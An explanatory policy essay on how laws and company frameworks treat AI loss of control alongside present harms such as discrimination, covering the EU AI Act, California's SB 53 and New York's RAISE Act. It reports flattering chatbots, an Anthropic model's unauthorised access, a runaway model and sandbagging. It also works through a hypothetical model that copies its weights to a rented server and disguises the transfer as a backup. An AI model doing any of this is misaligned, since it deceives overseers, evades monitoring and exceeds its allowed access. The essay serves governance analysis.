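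The February report has no chapter on discrimination, so a minister who reads only that report may think the subject less important than its writers do. The UN panel avoids that problem but has less room for each subject. Its treatment of loss of control is much shorter than the chapter by Bengio and colleagues.

### Should the two be separate?

Suppose a bank's AI system approves 60% of loan applications from one group of customers and 45% from another group whose finances are just as good. An inspector can measure the gap, a rejected customer can complain, and a court can order the bank to pay compensation and change the system. The Council of Europe's treaty relies on this kind of remedy and requires that affected people get enough information to contest a decision.

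None of this works for a society that has permanently lost control of its AI systems. There would be no earlier cases to measure, and possibly no court able to enforce a judgment. Prevention would have to succeed, and it would have to rely on theory and tests. The people responsible are different too. Any bank, hospital or police force can use a discriminatory system, but only a few companies can build the most capable models. These are good reasons for different rules and inspectors.

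Diplomats also have reason to handle loss of control separately because disagreement about it can delay agreement on present harms. If the General Assembly's resolution had included a claim about loss of control, some governments might have demanded a vote, and the norms on privacy and discrimination would have lost the authority of unanimous support. But governments can cover both subjects in one text if the wording is loose enough, as they did in the Bletchley Declaration.

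Critics of handling loss of control separately point out that it can have the same cause as present harms. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company wanted helpful answers, but it said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users, and this had partly trained the model to give pleasing ones. The same gap between what developers reward and what they want, also seen in the agent that put a bucket over its head, is one of the main reasons for expecting misalignment in more capable systems. Governments that treat flattery as a consumer problem and misalignment as a security problem may fund two groups to study the same mistake. But problems with the same cause may still need different solutions, since making a chatbot less flattering would probably do nothing to stop an agent from attacking a software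 project.

A second objection is that small harms can build into large ones. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an *accumulative* one, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption weaken a society's institutions until a shock it could once have survived brings it down. If that is right, protecting privacy and honest public information would also help prevent an existential catastrophe, and an office that looks only for dangerous models would miss this risk. The UN panel makes a similar but more modest claim, that misleading AI content is gradually eroding the shared reality that public trust and democratic debate depend on.

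However, societies also repair themselves, by passing laws, inventing defences or getting used to a new technology. Nobody has observed AI harms accumulating to the point of collapse, so Kasirzadeh's scenario is speculative too. It is a good reason to watch how present harms interact, but it doesn't show that they will end in catastrophe.

Separating present harms from loss of control seems most useful for rules about what developers must prevent. It seems least useful for rules that produce information, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and access for outside researchers, because these help with both kinds of harm. If a model deceives its user, an agency that collects reports of AI failures can have specialists in both subjects read the report without first deciding whether the deception is a consumer problem or an early sign of something worse.

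### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The remaining objection is that attention is limited, so either present harms or future risks will be neglected. In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial headlined *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Many researchers who study bias and surveillance made the same complaint, and some suspected that companies liked talking about future disasters because it drew attention away from what their products were already doing.

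Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom, with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about immediate harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Everyone then rated how concerned they were about various AI risks.

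Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. Because Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, the difference in concern about catastrophe can't be due to anxious people choosing to read about it.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public stop caring about discrimination, but much weaker evidence about governments. People can become more worried about one thing without becoming less worried about another, but an official can't spend the same hours on both loss of control and biased welfare software. Newspapers' front pages and foundations' budgets are limited in the same way. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also different from following the news for a year. To test whether policymakers get distracted, researchers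 would need to look at resources such as hearings, staff and spending, and see whether more for one subject meant less for the other.

The General Assembly adopted its resolution and the Council of Europe adopted its treaty in 2024, after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit had put catastrophic risk in the news. Public alarm evidently didn't prevent either of them, though we can't know whether they would have been stronger without it. Loss of control was the subject that soon faded from the summits' agenda, despite the alarm of 2023.

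### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are an exception to the apparent pattern that governments agree on harms they can see and put off those they can't. Once switched on, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some already exist, including ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles, and in Ukraine both sides have used drones that can home in on a target after losing contact with the operator. It is easy to see how such a weapon could kill the wrong person, even without a theory of superintelligence.

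Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under a UN convention on conventional arms but still have no treaty on them. A group of government experts has been working on elements of a possible agreement, but governments have left open whether it would be binding. The United States has preferred non-binding commitments, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The delay has more to do with military incentives and procedure than with doubts about whether the danger is real. Armies want these weapons because they react faster than people and keep working when an enemy jams the radio link. A country that gave them up would fear that its rivals had not. Compliance would be hard to check, since the difference between a drone that needs human approval to fire and one that doesn't may be a few lines of software. The convention's members also decide by consensus, so any one government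 can block an agreement. In the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 166 countries voted in December 2024 for a resolution calling for further talks on these weapons, and three voted against.

The texts on present harms mostly avoid military AI. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution covers only non-military AI, and the Council of Europe's treaty leaves out national defence. UNESCO's members, including Russia, did agree in 2021 that, as a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems. States can accept such a principle much more easily in a voluntary text on ethics than in a treaty that inspectors might one day use to examine their missiles.

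Governments have also agreed to prevent a harm before it became common. In 1995, under the same convention, they banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, although armies had hardly used them. It helped that the weapon was easy to define, the injury was easy to imagine, and few generals thought they needed it. There is far more to observe with autonomous weapons, but armies would also give up far more by accepting a ban.

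Better evidence about loss of control might therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement. Agreement is easier in one respect than it is for weapons, because no government gains from an AI system that nobody controls. But rules to prevent loss of control could slow the development of systems that companies and armies very much want. Governments are likely to agree first on rules that require them to give up little. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did so although no AI system had ever launched one, and the agreement did not require either president to give up anything he was known to want.

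## Laws and company rules that name loss of control

Most of the rules on loss of control that have become law require few sacrifices from companies. The European Union and California have such laws in force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the largest AI companies have their own policies. Nearly all of these rules require developers to assess the risk, disclose something about it and report incidents, but very few set a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

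### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a tier for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), that threshold covered every frontier model at the time. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

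The Act's binding articles don't name loss of control. Its preamble mentions only "unintended issues of control", the wording used in the Bletchley Declaration. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary guide that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always consider, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code lists discrimination and privacy only as examples to consider when looking for other systemic risks.

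For each of the four, a company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, tests the model's capabilities and propensities, and estimates the harm's probability and severity, either as numbers or in words such as "moderate". The company also sets *risk tiers*, measurable levels based mainly on capability, which must include at least one the model hasn't reached. It then estimates when one of its models will reach a higher tier. Samwald and colleagues allow it to use surveys and pooled forecasts for this, so such forecasts now have a small role in regulation, whether or not they are reliable.

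A company that signs the Code promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, after allowing a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. This limits what the company can do, but the company chooses what level of risk is acceptable and justifies it to the regulator. The Code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. Its version of the principle is closer to the weak one than the strong one, since companies have to consider where the technology is heading but don't have to prove that it is safe.

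Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, X has signed only its safety chapter, and Meta has not signed, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act but must show compliance another way.

The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order changes. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the large-scale harms that providers must address.

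The Act treats present harms differently. It bans some systems, such as those that unfairly score people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Since 2 December 2026, it has also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. For "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, the Act sets requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

However, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that the Council of the EU adopted an amendment, the AI Omnibus, on 29 June 2026. It moved most of the rules to 2 December 2027, and the European Commission gives August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. In December 2026 the AI Office can therefore fine a company for failing to assess loss of control, while the Act's requirements for hiring software don't yet apply. Ordinary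 discrimination law still covers that software, and the EU delayed the rules mainly because technical standards weren't ready, so the order in which the rules take effect is little evidence of which harm the EU considers worse.

### The first test of the European rules

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes requests about two incidents that summer: the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases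 (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches these incidents. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and argues that OpenAI's runaway model was still in internal testing. OpenAI filed a serious incident report anyway. Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required one in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

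Signatories to the Code have promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, so they may have promised more than the Act can compel. This gap is more serious for loss of control than for discrimination, because a model could escape from the company still building it, while a biased hiring program harms no applicants until somebody uses it to screen them.

### California and New York

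The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

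The law therefore treats loss of control as one possible cause of a disaster of a stated size. An escaped model that injured nobody and did $900 million of damage would not meet the threshold. The "single incident" requirement also largely excludes passive loss of control, which is gradual.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, how it responds, and how it handles the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers may not punish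 safety staff who report a serious danger.

The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be about $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times as much.

SB 53 makes a developer's published promises enforceable but mostly leaves their content to the developer. A developer that promises very little therefore has little to breach, although the public can see what it promised. A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

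New York's governor signed a first version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amended law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports. It sets a stricter deadline than California's law for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and large developers must register with the office and pay its costs.

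The amendment weakened New York's law in other ways. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed that ban, which was the only provision that could have stopped a release because of the model's danger. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

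### Proposals in Washington

Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law, but its members have made a wide range of proposals. Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, lists the AI Risk Evaluation Act among the texts that deal with loss of control. The bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, would put advanced models through a federal testing programme. Soares reports that after the Hugging Face breach, other lawmakers proposed that developers be able to suspend or shut down their models in an emergency.

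The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal AI department. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would cover existing systems. If it does, that is a serious problem even for people who want to stop superintelligence, because a ban on a future danger has to define the danger's early signs without outlawing useful products that share them.

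Anthropic circulated a much milder bill, which Politico published on 16 October. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It is difficult to show that a speculative risk is "imminent". Someone who thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years could want it blocked and still lose in court.

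President Donald Trump has sounded more worried about AI at some times than at others. The Associated Press reported that he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, and three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to work on AI. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails" so long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". These statements don't show which binding rules, if any, he would sign.

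### China

The *AI Safety Governance Framework* is China's official text on loss of control, published by a national standards committee under the country's internet regulator. The first version, from 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance, so no event triggers a legal duty and nobody can be fined for ignoring it. China's binding AI rules mostly cover present harms and content. For example, they require companies to label AI-generated images.

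The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, started a separate *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which reached version 2.0 in July 2026. The first version, from 2025, set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for dangers that no developer should accept. Developers were supposed to strengthen safeguards for a model that crossed a yellow line, and to suspend development or deployment of one that crossed a red line. On paper, this is stricter than anything in American law, but it is voluntary.

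*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report for the China-based World Internet Conference, gives a sense of the priorities of a group that includes many Chinese companies and institutes. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) put crime, false information and failures of critical systems first. They group loss of control with catastrophic and existential risks, whose triggers they call insufficiently understood, and recommend "forward-looking assessment". For harms that would be hard to reverse, they want developers to set capability thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut systems down. Of the 24 countries they examined, fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

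### What companies promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company rewrote in April 2025, divides severe risks into two classes. One class, the *tracked categories*, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines a "High" and a "Critical" level of capability for each of these categories. It promises to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and even during development for a model at the Critical level.

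The *research categories* have no such levels, and OpenAI promises mainly to study them. They include acting autonomously for long periods, copying and sustaining itself, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test. Much of what an AI system would need to escape human control therefore has no levels, though self-improvement is the main exception. The research categories also include nuclear and radiological weapons, so they aren't reserved for speculative risks.

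Google DeepMind also treats misalignment differently from misuse. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it set capability levels for misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, but described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The company focuses on whether a model could understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control if nobody added safeguards. If it could, DeepMind suggests using automated systems to monitor the model's reasoning. The company accepts that this monitoring may stop working on more capable models and has no finished plan for that case.

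Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relies more on written arguments. Under version 3.0, from February 2026, the company publishes regular reports on how dangerous its models are, including the chance that a misaligned model would sabotage important work. It also dropped its firm 2023 promise to pause. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. This approach can account for a model's propensities and how well people monitor it, which a capability threshold leaves out, but it is hard to tell in advance what finding would make Anthropic stop.

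### What moves a risk into a stricter class

OpenAI has the most explicit test for which risks to track. A risk must plausibly be able to cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be measurable and new compared with what was possible before, and the harm must be sudden or impossible to repair.

A model that copies itself to other computers and pays for its own servers is more plausible after the incidents of 2026 than it was in 2025. It would also be new, and people might never find all the copies. Evaluators can measure whether a model can copy itself, at least in a simulated network, so a company could reasonably decide to track this ability. Sandbagging is much harder to measure, because a model that was very good at it would look like one that couldn't do the task. A better test might therefore justify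 moving sandbagging into the tracked class even if models had become no more dangerous.

Evidence has a different role in the laws. Under the European Code, companies must always consider loss of control, and evidence determines which tier a model has reached and whether the company may proceed. In California, a risk counts once it is "foreseeable and material". The legislature didn't say how many experiments or what kind of incident would meet that standard, and the developer is the first to decide. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and developer, but those definitions determine who must comply, not which risks count.

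| Instrument | Danger covered | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | People can't reliably direct, change or shut down a model | Training above 10^25 operations | Assess the risk, proceed only if acceptable, report incidents | AI Office | In force; Code voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Model evades control and causes a disaster of stated size | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Attorney general | In force |
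| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same, plus registration | Attorney general and a new state office | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and "precursor" traits | Building such a system | Don't build it | New federal department | Proposed |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government proves the risk in court | Keep the model off the market | Courts | Draft |
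| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | AI that escapes human control, among many others | None | Follow guidance | None | Published, not binding |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Severe risks, including loss of control | Yellow and red lines (first version) | Add safeguards, then suspend | None | Version 2.0 published, voluntary |
| OpenAI's framework | Self-improvement tracked; replication and sandbagging studied | High or Critical capability | Have safeguards before release or during development | OpenAI | April 2025 version |
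| Google DeepMind's framework | Model undermines human control | Enough awareness and stealth | Monitor the model's reasoning | Google DeepMind | September 2025 version |
| Anthropic's policy | Sabotage by a misaligned model | Regular reports | Argue publicly how large the risk is | Anthropic | Version 3.0, February 2026 |

California's attorney general can enforce the framework a large developer publishes under SB 53, but that framework may be a separate document from the company's voluntary policy.

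### A copy on an outside server

In a hypothetical case, a large American developer that has signed the European Code sells a model in California and the EU and also uses it internally. On Tuesday 10 November 2026, its engineers discover that the model, while working on a long programming task, has copied its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside server that it had rented. They delete the copy that evening. Nobody is hurt, and the only loss is a $400 bill.

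Under the Code, the company should tell the AI Office by 15 November. Samwald and colleagues count a model's "self-exfiltration" as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days of learning that their model was involved. The report would explain what happened, what harm resulted and how the company responded. The company would have to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If the incident suggested that the risk might no longer be acceptable, the company would also have to review its framework.

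The Code's wording on self-exfiltration is fairly plain, and a company that had signed it would look foolish arguing that it didn't cover this case. The company's lawyers could still object that the Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and that $400 isn't serious harm.

Under California's SB 53, whether the company must report the incident depends on how the model copied itself. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, the theft or escape of a model's weights and loss of control, count only if someone is killed or injured, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. None of that happened here. The fourth doesn't apply if the model copied itself openly, so in that case the company owes no incident report.

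The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. For example, the model might have labelled the transfer as a routine backup so that the monitoring software would ignore it. The company would then have to report this by 25 November, but only if the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The company would be the first to judge whether it did, and has an obvious interest in the answer. It would not have to report the deception if it had happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

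| What happened | EU Code | California | New York, if it happened in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model copied itself openly | 5 days | No report | No report |
| Model disguised the copying | 5 days | 15 days, if catastrophic risk materially increased | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| The copying led to someone's injury | 5 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |

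The company might still have to mention the open copying in its regular summary for the Office of Emergency Services, if it made a catastrophic risk assessment that covered the incident. An employee on the safety team could also report the copying to the attorney general, with legal protection, if they reasonably believed it showed a specific and substantial danger to the public. Neither route guarantees that the state learns of the incident.

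The first version of New York's law might have covered it. National Law Review lists the "escape of model weights" among that version's reportable incidents. Nobody had to be hurt, but the incident had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law adopted California's definition.

A harmless escape is probably one of the most useful things a regulator could learn about, because it gives warning before anyone is hurt. The European rule therefore suits this risk better than California's. Models should not be copying themselves to outside servers often enough to overwhelm officials with reports, although a defender of California's approach could fairly worry that reports of trivial faults would overwhelm them if every odd event counted.

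### Why there are few fixed limits

The rules in force mostly rely on assessment, disclosure and incident reports. The clearest exceptions are the European promise to proceed only when risks are acceptable and the AI Office's power to withdraw a model. Even in these cases, the law doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The Code is more precise about encryption (at least 256-bit security when a company moves an unreleased model's weights) than about the acceptable chance of losing control.

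This is sensible given how little anyone knows. If a law banned models with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a company could cite the superforecasters of 2022 and continue, while an opponent could cite the participants at the AI safety summit and demand that it stop, and no inspector could settle who was right. Officials can check whether a company tested for deception, published the results and reported an incident on time. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to start with transparency and build the evidence for later rules.

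For this to work, somebody has to check the information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so the state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That seems right, because SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk but doesn't give the state power to test a model. The public can check even less, because incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The first anonymised summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027.

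The AI Office has the power to test models, but it may not have enough staff. In July 2026 it had 145, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its compliance team, and the Commission had asked for 38 more. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the Office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models, and shouldn't ignore loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" has occurred. SaferAI and other groups want the Office to use its powers early, since the first three to six months may shape enforcement for years.

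Others think the rules already go too far. Meta refused to sign the European Code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. The self-exfiltration rule gives that complaint some support. The Trump administration has attacked EU digital rules more generally as unfair to American companies, which could make the Commission reluctant to impose a large fine. In the United States, companies also complain that rules differ from state to state, though New York has now adopted most of California's text.

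People who doubt the danger and people who fear it both have reason to worry that companies will comply with these laws without learning much. A developer could test a model thoroughly, publish every result and satisfy each law, even if the model had behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Doubters would see the testing as a waste of money, while those who fear the danger would see the results as false reassurance. The Code requires companies to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

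Definitions are another shared problem. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* notes that laws and company policies use "loss of control" without a shared, practical understanding of what it means. SB 53 lists "loss of control" as an incident without defining it, so if an AI agent injured someone, a court might have to decide whether the legislature meant to include that case.
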